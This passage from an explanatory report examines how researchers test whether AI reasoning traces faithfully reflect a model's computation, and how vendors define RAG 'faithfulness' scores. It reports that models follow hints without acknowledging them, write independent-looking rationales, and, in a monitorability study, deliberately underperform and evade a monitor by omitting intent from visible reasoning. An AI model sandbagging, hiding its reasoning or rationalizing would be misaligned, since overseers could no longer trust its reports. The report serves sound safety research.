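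The criticism that such tests measure consistency between outputs therefore still applies to part of the hint test. Comparing the answers with and without the hint is an experiment on the model, but deciding whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint is a judgement about a text, much like an entailment checker's output. That judgement can be wrong in the same ways, and Young had no human labels to check it against.

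Zaman and Srivastava compared the labels from their judge, a small open model, with their own. The two sets agreed 80% of the time, but the judge missed 69% of the chains of thought that acknowledged the hint, and it was wrong about 64% of those it labeled as acknowledging the hint.

The result also depends on which text the classifier reads. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, searched the same models' outputs for keywords that acknowledged a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a final answer is usually much shorter and leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

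### A replication on thirty models

In 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, repeated the hint test on ten Claude models and twenty others. Anthropic had reported in the documentation for some earlier Claude models that those models used hints much less than before, in some settings almost never, and that the test was no longer informative. In the replication, every Claude model still followed hints. The newer ones followed wrong hints less often than the models from 2025, but far more often than "almost never".

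All thirty models were more faithful when the hint they followed was wrong, by a median of about 34 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from the test itself, which counts a correct hint only if the model got the question wrong without it. Models sometimes answer such questions correctly on a second attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. In those cases, reasoning that does not credit the hint may be accurate. The researchers therefore asked each question five times without the hint and dropped any that the model ever got right, which reduced the gap to 19 points. When they instead counted any mention of the hint, whether or not the reasoning relied on it, the gap was 21 points.

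A model that follows a correct hint can also write a valid argument for its answer, so the judge may not be able to tell whether the model needed the hint. When the hint is wrong, a sound argument is much harder to find, so the model may be more likely to mention the hint.

The researchers could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often than reported, and the researchers could not explain why. Its reasoning also seemed far more faithful, perhaps because of the judge. On the same transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it a much higher score than Claude 3 Opus, whose score was close to the original 39%. Nobody has labels that would show which judge is right. Young's figures for DeepSeek-R1, 94.8% and 74.8%, are also far above 39%.

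The replication has other weaknesses. On one of the two question sets, only 14 to 63 questions per model could be used for correct hints, except for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 238. Many of the newer models show only a summary of their reasoning, so the judge scored the summary. Chen and colleagues had not published their judge's prompt, so Redwood had to write a new one. A person designed the experiments, and an automated AI system ran them. The designer was about 85% confident that the basic conclusions were accurate.

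### When the reasoning leaves the hint out

Even a perfect classifier would leave open what an unmentioned hint means. For their causal mediation analysis of such cases, Zaman and Srivastava combined questions and reasoning from different runs and recorded the probability of the hinted answer. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Question | Reasoning | Probability of the hinted answer |
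|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.40 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.45 |

direct effect = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30

indirect effect = 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35

The indirect effect comes from the reasoning alone, since the question in that run contains no hint. For the professor's hint, it was often about as large as the direct effect in the real experiments. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when metadata gave the answer, and generally smaller when black squares marked the answers.

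This method tests whether the reasoning affects the answer, instead of only comparing texts. But reasoning can help produce the answer and still mislead the reader. A model might see the professor's hint, write a spurious argument for B that doesn't mention the hint, and then choose B because of that argument. The reader wouldn't learn why the model argued for B.

Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence that such reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful comes from repeated sampling. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint would mention it. With 16 responses, one small model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once. But if a model mentions a hint in only 13% of its responses, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A high chance of at least one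 mention therefore does not show that the other responses were merely incomplete. For the other kinds of hint, the chance hardly rose as *k* increased, which Zaman and Srivastava take as evidence against occasional, random honesty, but the same would happen if the model almost never mentioned those hints.

### Changing the reasoning text

Another family of tests leaves the question alone and changes the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues introduced four versions in 2023:

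| Test | What the researchers do | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer | The answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | Put an error into one step and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the beginning and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |

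Researchers who changed the reasoning text of Claude models found that it influenced the models' answers much more on some tasks than on others. Because the researchers control the text, a changed answer is evidence that the model uses what it has written, but not that the text describes the rest of the computation.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Suppose someone asks a model which river runs through the capital of Germany, and it writes, "The capital of Germany is Berlin. Berlin lies on the Spree." If researchers replace these sentences with dots, the model can recall both facts and still answer "the Spree". The reasoning then fails the test, although it may describe exactly how the model found the answer.

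A changed answer can mislead too. If the researchers write that the capital is Bonn, the model may answer "the Rhine" because it relies on the text it was given. That would not show how it reached its original answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) raise both problems and conclude that testing whether the reasoning matches a model's internal knowledge requires changing the model's parameters.

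### Erasing a reasoning step from the model

Tutek and colleagues' own test does this through unlearning, which is training that makes a model less likely to produce certain text:

1. Ask the model for an answer with and without a chain of thought, and keep the questions where the two answers match.
2. Split the chain of thought into sentences.
3. For each sentence, start from the original model and train it to make the content words in that sentence less likely. Change only the parts of the network that researchers believe store facts.
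4. Check that the model still answers other questions as before.
5. Ask the original question again, without a chain of thought.

The chain of thought counts as faithful if erasing any one sentence changes the answer. In the river example, a model that can no longer recall that Berlin lies on the Spree should give a different answer. It cannot reconstruct the fact, whereas it could when the researchers only removed the text.

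Across four small models and four sets of questions, between 22% and 71% of the chains of thought passed this test. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, more passed it than passed the test of adding mistakes. Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as a lower limit, because a chain of thought can fail if the unlearning did not work or if the model had another way to reach the answer.

The figures could also be too high, because unlearning sometimes changes answers it should not affect. For Llama-3-8B on one set of questions, erasing a sentence changed about 4% of the answers to other questions. A chain of thought passed if erasing any one of its sentences changed the answer, and a typical chain had about five sentences. If accidental changes were independent, about 20% of the chains would pass by chance, while 31% actually passed. Accidental changes probably cluster on questions where the model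 is unsure, so the share passing by chance should be lower than 20%. The problem is also smaller for most of the other results.

This test is less open than the previous ones to the objection that it measures only output consistency, because it changes the model's stored knowledge and removes the reasoning text from the final run. But it can only test what the model wrote down. In Mayne and colleagues' heart disease example, erasing the link between chest pain and heart disease might change the diagnosis. The explanation would then pass even though it left out the patient's age.

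### Blocking paths inside the model

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask whether information from the prompt reaches the answer through the chain of thought or bypasses it. They look for three properties:

- Sufficiency: someone who sees only the reasoning could predict the answer.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds little information about the answer.
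- Necessity: the answer depends on the reasoning.

To measure the last two, they stop the answer from attending to (drawing information from) either the prompt or the reasoning, then compare its probabilities with those from a normal run:

necessity = Σ *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is the normal probability of each possible answer and *q* is its probability when the model is blocked from attending to the reasoning. If blocking changes the probabilities of two answers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the score is 0.37. If blocking changes nothing, the score is zero. Jia and colleagues also use gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change to each word's internal representation would affect the answer.

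Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models that had switched to hinted answers. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B had acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The gradient measures and the measure of sufficiency also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The attention-based measure of necessity gave the opposite ranking, so they conclude that it is unreliable on its own and rely mainly on gradients.

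This is thin evidence for either measure. With only two models to rank, a measure that ranked models at random would have a 50% chance of getting the order right. The measures were also compared against a reading of text, which has all the problems that Young found. A model that openly follows a hint might score low on necessity, because the hint is still in the prompt when the researchers block the reasoning.

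Blocking attention intervenes on the model's computation, but it tests the path that information takes, which may differ from what is written in the reasoning. The model reads the prompt while it writes its reasoning, so the internal values at those words can carry a hint from the prompt to the answer even if no word mentions it. If the answer can attend to the reasoning but not to the prompt, the reasoning could pass the test as complete even though a human reader would not find the hint in it.

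Wang and colleagues find internal "concepts" with a tool that separates a model's activations into many simpler features. They run the model with and without a chain of thought and identify the concepts active at the answer in both runs. They then remove those concepts from the run without a chain of thought and measure how far the answer's probability falls. Removing the same number of other concepts had almost no effect.

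The overlap between the two runs only weakly predicted this causal effect. When overlap was above the median, the chance of an above-median effect was 54%, compared with 50% by default. An internal measure that only counts shared concepts therefore still measures consistency, as Wang and colleagues accept. Their causal measure avoids that problem but does not check what the sentences mean. Some important shared concepts never appeared in the written reasoning. Removing the most strongly active concepts had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones, so the test may mainly find the strongest concepts.

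### Testing the tests on known reasoning

Researchers could tell how well these measures work if they had a model whose reasoning they already knew. *A Causal Lens* comes closest to this. In it, Zaman and Srivastava edit models to believe false facts. In one task, a model counts how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The correct answer is two. A model edited to believe that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture should also answer two, but for a different reason.

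Lanham and colleagues' tests gave inconsistent results when used to identify which explanation matched the edit. On a fact-checking task, the filler-token test favoured the right explanation 82% of the time for a Qwen model and 28% for a Gemma model. Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure, but it beat chance in only five of eight comparisons. No measure beat chance on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

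Some of the lowest scores make the measures look worse than they are, because a measure gets no credit when it scores both explanations the same, and pass-or-fail tests often produce such ties. When Zaman and Srivastava used the change in the answer's probability instead of a pass-or-fail result, the filler-token score for the Qwen model rose from below 1% to 82%. The benchmark can show that a measure fails on these examples, but a good result would not show that the measure works on a model's ordinary reasoning.

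### Whether the measures agree

Sun, Wang and colleagues (*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, 2026) trained three small models to do better on one faithfulness measure and checked whether their scores on the others improved. They left out hint tests because of Young's results. Training towards the unlearning test usually improved scores on the tests that alter or analyse the text, in 24 of 30 comparisons on one set of questions and 23 of 25 on another. Among Lanham and colleagues' four tests, training on one improved scores on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on the first set and 51 of 72 on the second. If the direction of each change were random, about 36 of the 72 would improve in each set.

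The measures therefore have something in common, but it may not be faithfulness. A model that becomes less certain of its answers would change them more easily when researchers damage its reasoning or erase a fact, so it could score higher on several tests at once. The gains were also small. On one set of questions, even training directly on the unlearning test raised the average score by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

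Zaman and Srivastava compared the tests on chains of thought that had already failed the hint test. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of those they could test passed the unlearning test, and up to 60% passed the filler-token test. A Gemma model's chains of thought passed the filler-token test more often and the unlearning test less often. Zaman and Srivastava take these results as evidence that the hint test is too harsh, but the results do not refute that test's finding that the model failed to report a particular influence.

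The heart disease explanation shows how test results can differ without any test being wrong. Changing the patient's age would reveal that the explanation left out something important. Replacing the explanation with dots might change the diagnosis, if the sentence about chest pain had made the model more confident. Unlearning might show that the diagnosis depends on the model's stored information about chest pain. The explanation could then fail the first test and pass the other two, and a doctor who saw only a single "faithfulness" score would not learn that age had decided the diagnosis.

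## Summaries of a model's reasoning, where both properties apply

Several leading AI companies show users at most a summary of a model's chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, states that they never receive the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and on recent models the summary field is empty unless the programmer requests it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement. Summaries are optional, and some customers may have to verify their organization first. Google also offers summaries of the model's "raw thoughts", and its *Gemini thinking* warns that these summaries may be empty.

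Someone who reads a summary of a model's reasoning usually wants to know how the model reached its answer. They can learn this from the summary only if it is faithful to the reasoning text and the reasoning text is faithful to the computation. The first condition is source faithfulness, *f*(summary, reasoning text), with the reasoning text as the source. The second is reasoning faithfulness, *g*(model, input, answer, reasoning text).

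In an example from OpenAI's guide, someone asks for the capital of France. According to the summary, the model considered adding a hint of Paris's charm to its reply but decided to be direct. It answers, "The capital of France is Paris." A customer can see that the summary fits the answer, but can't see whether the reasoning text mentioned charm or whether charm played any part in the computation.

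### Multiplying the two steps

Suppose that a hint changes a model's answer in 100 cases. The reasoning text admits this in 70 of them, and the summary keeps 80% of those admissions:

share the reader sees = share the reasoning admits × share of admissions the summary keeps = 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56

The reader learns about the hint in 56 cases. In 30 of the other 44, the reasoning never mentioned the hint. In the remaining 14, the reasoning mentioned it but the summary left it out. A better summarizer could fix those 14 cases but not the 30, and the reader cannot tell the two kinds apart.

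The 80% also differs from an ordinary source-faithfulness score, because a summarizer could drop all 70 admissions and still score 100% under Maynez and colleagues' definition. The question-answering checker QAGS would not detect the omissions either, because it takes its questions from the summary.

A summary that does not mention the hint is therefore only modest evidence that the hint had no effect. Suppose the hint affects half of all answers, and the summary never mentions it when it has no effect. If a summary does not mention the hint, the chance that the hint affected the answer is still 0.44 ÷ (0.44 + 1), or 31%. If the full reasoning text did not mention the hint either, the chance would be 23%.

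### An accurate summary of misleading reasoning

In Mayne and colleagues' heart disease example, the patient's age changed the model's answer, but the explanation mentioned only chest pain. Suppose this explanation is the reasoning text, and a summary of it also mentions only chest pain. An entailment checker would find support for every sentence, a question-answering checker would get the same answers from both texts, and a careful annotator would agree with them. The summary would pass every check against its source, but a doctor reading it would not learn that age changed the diagnosis.

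Now suppose the summarizer guesses that age mattered and says so. The summary describes the computation more accurately, but the reasoning text does not support the claim about age. A source checker should flag that claim as an extrinsic hallucination, like the correct but unsupported election year in the BBC example. Deleting it would make the summary more faithful to its source but leave the doctor less informed.

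OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports reasoning that would cause this problem. In two tests, deliberately changing the model's input shifted its answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. An accurate summary would repeat that rationale. In one of these tests, about patients' opinions, Astra's final answers cited the change more often than its predecessor's did, even though its chain of thought was less informative.

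Summarizers may also have to interpret unclear reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra and found that it reasons in a compressed style, with more phrases of unclear meaning than before. If a summarizer turns such a phrase into a fluent sentence, the reader gets no sign that the original could have meant something else.

### What the visible answer leaves out

Better data exist on a related comparison, between a model's thinking and its final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint. In the 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted wrong answer, Young searched the thinking and the answer separately for words that acknowledge the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". This extends Young's earlier count of keywords in the same models' outputs by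 matching each answer with its own thinking.

| Thinking | Visible answer | Cases | Share of the 10,506 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Leaves it out | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Leaves it out | Mentions the hint | 48 | 0.5% |
| Leaves it out | Leaves it out | 1,236 | 11.8% |

All four percentages are shares of the cases in which the model followed the hint. At one point Young describes the 55.4% as a share of the cases in which the thinking mentions the hint, but as a share of those 9,222 cases it would be 63.1%. In another 1,236 cases, neither the thinking nor the answer mentions the hint, so someone who read only the answers would miss it in 67.2% of all the cases in which the model followed it.

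The two-step calculation works here as well. The thinking mentions the hint in 87.8% of cases, and the answer also mentions it in 36.9% of those, so both mention it in 32.4% of all cases. Most of the loss therefore happens between the thinking and the answer. But when an answer does mention the hint, the thinking almost always does too (3,402 of 3,450 cases).

These figures do not show how much a summary would leave out, since nobody asked the models to summarize their thinking. Young read more than 60 cases and found that the most common kind of omission was a single-letter answer, which leaves out the reasoning but does not misreport it. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention a hint in any of its 819 answers.

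On a question about diabetes and catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking noted a medical reason to choose option B, while the hint pointed to option D. Its answer argued for D because diabetes dilutes the urine and so reduces mineral deposits, an argument that did not appear in the thinking. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that it would avoid stating that an option was false "to avoid confusion". Young takes this as direct evidence of planned suppression, but it could also be a plan to write a simpler answer.

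The share of cases in which only the thinking mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The overall figure of 55.4% therefore describes this mix of models, not reasoning models in general.

The keyword search probably exaggerates the gap. Some of the keywords, including "consistent", "source" and "pattern", are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of tokens of thinking than in a short answer. Young's definition of a followed hint also includes cases where the model would have given the same answer without the hint, so the hints may not have caused all of these answers.

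Cut-off outputs are a smaller concern. About 6.5% of the outputs reached a length limit. Young reports that only the thinking mentioned the hint in 65.6% of these and 47.4% of the rest. The weighted average of those two figures is 48.6%, not 55.4%, so at least one of them must be wrong or come from a different sample.

### Asking for the reasoning in the open

Researchers who cannot see a model's thinking sometimes ask it to write its reasoning in the visible output. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this approach on six open and proprietary models. The two kinds of reasoning differed in how much the model talked to itself, checked its work, switched approaches, signposted its structure and planned its reply. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell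 them apart more than 90% of the time. The gap grew on harder questions and when the reasoning changed the final answer.

The difference also affected what a monitor could detect. In one experiment, models deliberately did badly on a test, knowing that a monitor would read their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 escaped detection 47% of the time when it reasoned in the output and 8% when it reasoned in its thinking, mainly because models left statements of intent out of their visible reasoning. Visible reasoning was also less revealing in a hint test when the models knew about the monitor. A researcher who tested only visible reasoning could therefore underestimate how much the hidden reasoning reveals.

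For the Claude models, part of the difference in style may come from a summarizer. Anthropic says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, so unless the researchers had special access, the "thinking" they studied may have been a summary. That could help explain why classifiers trained on other companies' models worked poorly on Claude.

### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October. They looked for five kinds of information:

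- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the model's architecture
- how readable the chain of thought is
- how faithful it is to the computation
- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor
- how much the chain of thought helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions

All three companies fully reported the last of these and only partly reported the others. Their partial reporting on faithfulness took quite different forms. Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful thinking from an automated audit of its models' behaviour. The audit keeps finding some, though less in the more powerful models. OpenAI's card for Astra suggests that the model is less faithful than an earlier one in some settings. Google DeepMind does not regularly cover faithfulness in its safety reports, though it has studied it in separate research papers.

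Davies and Bearman do not think a single faithfulness score is enough, because reasoning can be unfaithful in at least three ways. A model may justify an answer it has already chosen, write words that help it compute the answer without describing the computation, or hide information in its choice of words. Each needs a different test, so they recommend that developers publish results for all three, from before and after the later stages of training, but none of the three companies does this.

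None of the five kinds of information covers the summary users read. A company could publish everything on the list without stating how often its summarizer drops or adds something important. Anthropic writes that summarization preserves the "key ideas" of the thinking, but provides no measurement in its guide to support this.

Summaries can also be missing. According to OpenAI's system card, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing when the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks. The institute had planned to monitor such tests with the summaries. If 80% of summaries went missing regardless of their content, the reader in the example above would learn about the hint in only 11 of the 100 cases.

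### What outsiders can test

Outsiders who see only summaries can still run a hint test, as Redwood Research did for many newer models in its replication. If the summary mentions the hint in 56% of the cases where it mattered, and the summarizer never adds a mention that wasn't in the reasoning, then the reasoning mentions the hint in at least 56% of those cases and the summarizer keeps at least 56% of those mentions. Each rate could be anywhere from 56% to 100%, and the test can't narrow that range.

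Mayne and colleagues' prediction test also works on summaries. A summary that passes contains information about the model, whether or not it resembles the reasoning text. If a summary fails, the problem could be in the reasoning or in the summary.

OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens for each response, so users can sometimes see how long the hidden reasoning is even when they cannot read it. A low count could be a warning sign, because according to OpenAI, most of Astra's decline in monitorability came from shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence, including some that were empty or nearly empty.

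Outsiders who cannot see the reasoning text cannot check whether the summary is faithful to it, although faithfulness to a source is normally the easier property to check. They also cannot run the tests that cut the reasoning short, add mistakes to it or reword it. Anthropic returns the full thinking only in encrypted form and tells customers to send it back unchanged. If the visible text is empty, Anthropic's server ignores anything a customer writes there.

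Companies have reasons to withhold a model's raw reasoning. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A summarizer may therefore have to omit some things deliberately, so it is harder to say how much a good summary should keep. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access to the raw reasoning only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Several developers have already done something similar by sharing raw chains of thought with METR for a pilot risk assessment.

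In the example above, an evaluator with that access could compare the two texts and find the 14 admissions that the summary dropped. The evaluator would find none in the other 30 cases, because the hint does not appear in the raw reasoning either.

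## What dashboards and metric catalogues report as faithfulness

Companies often monitor question-answering systems with software that scores the answers and shows the results on a dashboard. Many of these products include a score named "faithfulness", which measures faithfulness to sources. The software compares an answer with the passages the system retrieved, and doesn't test how the model produced the answer. But vendors calculate the score in different ways, and some describe it as if it measured more than faithfulness to sources.

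### Two rules for the same five claims

The best-known version comes from Ragas, an open-source library for evaluating RAG systems. According to Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a language model splits the answer into individual claims and checks whether each one follows from the retrieved passages. The score is:

faithfulness = claims that the passages support ÷ all claims in the answer

In one example, the passage describes Albert Einstein as a German-born theoretical physicist, born on 14 March 1879. The answer says he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The passage supports the claim about his birthplace but not the one about the date, so the answer scores 0.5.

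DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, the documentation of another open-source library, gives almost the same formula, dividing "truthful" claims by all claims. However, DeepEval counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict the passages, so claims about things absent from the passages also raise the score. DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, which documents an adaptation for the programming language Elixir, gives the formula explicitly as supported claims plus unverifiable claims, divided by all claims.

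Suppose that an answer based on the Einstein passage makes five claims:

- Einstein was a theoretical physicist (supported).
- He was born in Germany (supported).
- He won a Nobel Prize (unverifiable).
- He played the violin (unverifiable).
- He was born on 20 March 1879 (contradicted).

The answer scores 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 under the Ragas rule and 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 under the DeepEval rule. DeepEval's default pass mark is 0.5, so whether the answer passes depends on the rule. DeepEval has an option, off by default, to stop counting "ambiguous" claims as faithful, which would presumably lower the answer's score to 0.4.

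Extra passages also affect the two scores in opposite ways. If the answer stays the same, the judge makes no mistakes and the passages do not contradict one another, an extra passage can raise the Ragas score but not lower it, because it can add support for a claim but cannot remove any. The same passage can only lower the DeepEval score or leave it unchanged, because it may reveal new contradictions but cannot remove existing ones.

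DeepEval's documentation describes its rule inconsistently. According to its FAQ, a true claim still counts as unfaithful if the retrieved text does not contain it, which is the Ragas rule. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, also describes the score on its hosted service as a check of how many claims the context supports.

DeepEval can instead use Jev, the model that returns probabilities for set questions, for the whole evaluation. Jev returns a number for each of three questions: whether the passages support every claim, whether the answer is free of contradictions, and how much of the answer the passages ground. The score is the average of the three numbers, with the first counted twice. For the Einstein answer, Jev might return 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4, which gives (2 × 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.4) ÷ 4, or about 0.12. Changing this one setting could therefore lower the same answer's score from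 0.8 to about 0.12 under the same metric name.

In Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, the definition of faithfulness can depend on which model the customer picks as the judge. The instructions in AWS's *Amazon Nova Micro* allow a model to use its own knowledge unless the task requires it to rely on the context, and they treat evasive answers as faithful by default. The instructions in AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier* are stricter and have the judge assess how much of the answer is in the context. Both sets of instructions are for Bedrock's general model evaluations, not its RAG evaluations. AWS publishes its judges' instructions in full so that "non-scientists can understand how scores are derived", which lets customers see the difference.

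The monitoring company Datadog offers the Ragas score too, but Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* describes it as contradicting statements divided by all statements. This may be a slip in the documentation, since under that formula a higher score would be worse. The table compares the results for the Einstein answer, using the invented Jev probabilities and assuming that the task did not require the model to rely on the passage:

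| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 2 ÷ 5 | 0.4 |
| DeepEval, default | (2 + 2) ÷ 5 | 0.8 |
| DeepEval, judged by Jev | Weighted average of three answers | 0.12 |
| Datadog's description of Ragas | 1 ÷ 5 | 0.2 (lower is better) |
| AWS, judged by Nova Micro | "Most is faithful", 3 points out of 4 | 0.75 |

Vendors also disagree about what counts as one claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* treats each sentence as a claim and rejects the whole sentence if any part lacks support. In one of its examples, the answer's first sentence names the right director for *Titanic*, and the second lists Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as its stars. Because the part about Pitt is unsupported, the second sentence gets no credit for Winslet, and the answer scores 0.54. Ragas would probably split the second sentence into two claims and score the answer 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

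The judge's own knowledge can also affect the result. In another example from Ragas, the answer dates the first Super Bowl to 15 January 1967 and scores 1.0. But the passage gives that date only for the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" and never mentions the Super Bowl. Someone who did not know these were the same game could not confirm the answer from the passage. Ding and colleagues would call the claim "out-dependent".

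### Word overlap under the same name

IBM sells watsonx.governance, a product for monitoring AI systems. *Faithfulness Metric*, a page in the documentation for IBM's programming toolkit, lists four methods for calculating the score. The default measures word overlap between the answer and the source passages. The alternatives are a comparison of sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), an LLM judge, and a model named Granite Guardian. The score is labelled "Faithfulness" whichever method the customer uses, with a default minimum of 0.7.

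IBM does not give the formula for its default method there, but Relari, another vendor, defines a measure of this kind:

token overlap precision = words in the answer that also appear in the passages ÷ all words in the answer

If IBM's method works in the same way, it can pass a false sentence and fail a true one. The false sentence "Einstein was born on 20 March 1879" scores 0.71 and passes, because five of its seven words appear in the Einstein passage, all except "on" and "20". "The physicist came from Germany" is a fair paraphrase, but it scores 0.40 and fails, because only "the" and "physicist" appear in the passage. Langfuse, which sells software for monitoring language models, warns in *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* that lexical overlap "cannot tell a paraphrase from a fabrication".

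IBM's *Faithfulness evaluation metric*, last updated in May 2025, states that LLM judges calculate the company's answer-quality metrics, including faithfulness. Customers who have read only that page might not realize that the faithfulness score they see measures word overlap.

### A high score with no passages

Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o-mini answered each question from ten retrieved passages, and the same model then scored the answers with DeepEval's metrics. Bal and Puhan also ran the system with no passages at all:

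| | With passages (range of five methods) | Without passages |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.893 to 0.902 | 0.978 |
| Answer relevancy | 0.658 to 0.701 | 0.287 |

The system with no sources had the highest faithfulness score because DeepEval counts unverifiable claims as faithful, and with no sources to support or contradict them, all of its claims were unverifiable. A judge that applied the rule perfectly would have given 1.0, so the 0.022 shortfall presumably comes from judging errors. Under the Ragas rule, any of these answers that made a factual claim would have scored zero.

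Bal and Puhan call the result a measurement artefact and warn against reading faithfulness scores by themselves. But they also conclude from the scores near 0.9 that their prompt, which told the model to use only the passages, effectively suppressed hallucination. The result without passages undermines that conclusion. Under this rule, a model can add any amount of material from memory without lowering its score, as long as it does not contradict a passage, so the metric could not show whether the prompt worked.

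The Ragas rule can also reward an answer for containing very little. An answer such as "I don't know" makes no factual claims, so its score is zero divided by zero, which Langfuse's sample code sets to 1.0. This avoids penalizing a system for admitting that the documents don't contain the answer, but a system that always declined to answer would get a perfect score.

Systems that do answer can raise their scores by saying less. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) compares models on 7,253 decisions from 150 races, using a complete list of the relevant facts for each. The most precise leading model, whose claims had the best support, mentioned fewer than half of the relevant facts and ranked last when the score combined precision with coverage. Asking the models to be thorough did not close the gap.

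### Vendors that share only the word

Most of these companies' definitions make clear that they mean faithfulness to sources, not to reasoning. Langfuse uses faithfulness as a synonym for groundedness, the degree to which the retrieved context supports an answer. Ragas defines it only as consistency with the context, and ValidMind, which makes software for testing and documenting models, repeats the Ragas definition correctly. Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator* also measures source faithfulness, but it compares an AI agent's response with the earlier conversation instead of retrieved passages.

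The three largest cloud providers also define their metrics fairly carefully. AWS's *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance* defines faithfulness as how well responses avoid hallucination with respect to the retrieved texts. Bedrock also has two citation metrics. Citation precision is the share of cited passages that the response cites correctly, and citation coverage is how well the cited passages support the response. Neither definition implies that the model used the passages it cited.

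Microsoft calls its version "groundedness". According to Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, an LLM judge scores from 1 to 5 how well a response aligns with its context, and a score of 3 or more passes by default. A separate completeness score covers what the response leaves out. The judge's instructions in Microsoft's *GroundednessEvaluator.cs* define groundedness as how faithfully a response adheres to the information in the context, which is again the ordinary sense of faithfulness to sources.

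Google Cloud's documentation shows the limits of its score most clearly, because it lets customers check any text, including a "human-generated blurb". Like *f*(output, source), the score does not depend on who or what wrote the text.

However, Google's tool also returns citations. It finds them after the text has been written, so for a human-written blurb they can't show what the author read. A developer could display the same kind of citation next to a chatbot's answer, which would be post-rationalization by design, and users couldn't tell that a separate program had added it. Google claims only that the citations support an answer, not that they show where it came from.

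Google is less careful about factuality. It describes the score as a sign of "the overall accuracy of the response", but the score indicates accuracy only if the reference texts are accurate.

### Vendors that infer the process from the text

IBM goes further in both *Faithfulness evaluation metric* and *Evaluation metrics*, promising attributions that show "the most important sentences that contribute to the model output". This sounds like what Worledge and colleagues call contributive attribution. But IBM's programming examples give the metric only the question, the context and the generated text. With those, software can find sentences that support or resemble the answer, but it cannot tell which ones influenced the answer without rerunning the model.

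In the warfarin example, a text comparison could list the definition of warfarin as important, although it had almost no influence on the answer. IBM may mean "contribute" loosely. It also infers influence from matching text in its "Coverage" metric, which is supposed to measure how far the output "is generated from the model input". IBM calculates this as the percentage of the output text that also appears in the input. The word "Berlin" would count towards that percentage whether the model took it from the input or recalled it from training.

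A newer version of IBM's *Evaluation metrics* lists faithfulness under answer quality and has a separate explainability group for LIME, SHAP and contrastive explanations. These methods explain which inputs affected a model's prediction. IBM therefore does not offer its faithfulness score as an explanation of a model's decisions.

Other vendors infer from a low score that the model relied on memory. Red Hat's *AutoRAG evaluation metrics* makes this inference when an answer has high correctness and low faithfulness. That combination is decent evidence, because memory is a likely source for a correct answer that the passages do not support. But the model could also have reached the answer by combining passages in a way that the checker missed.

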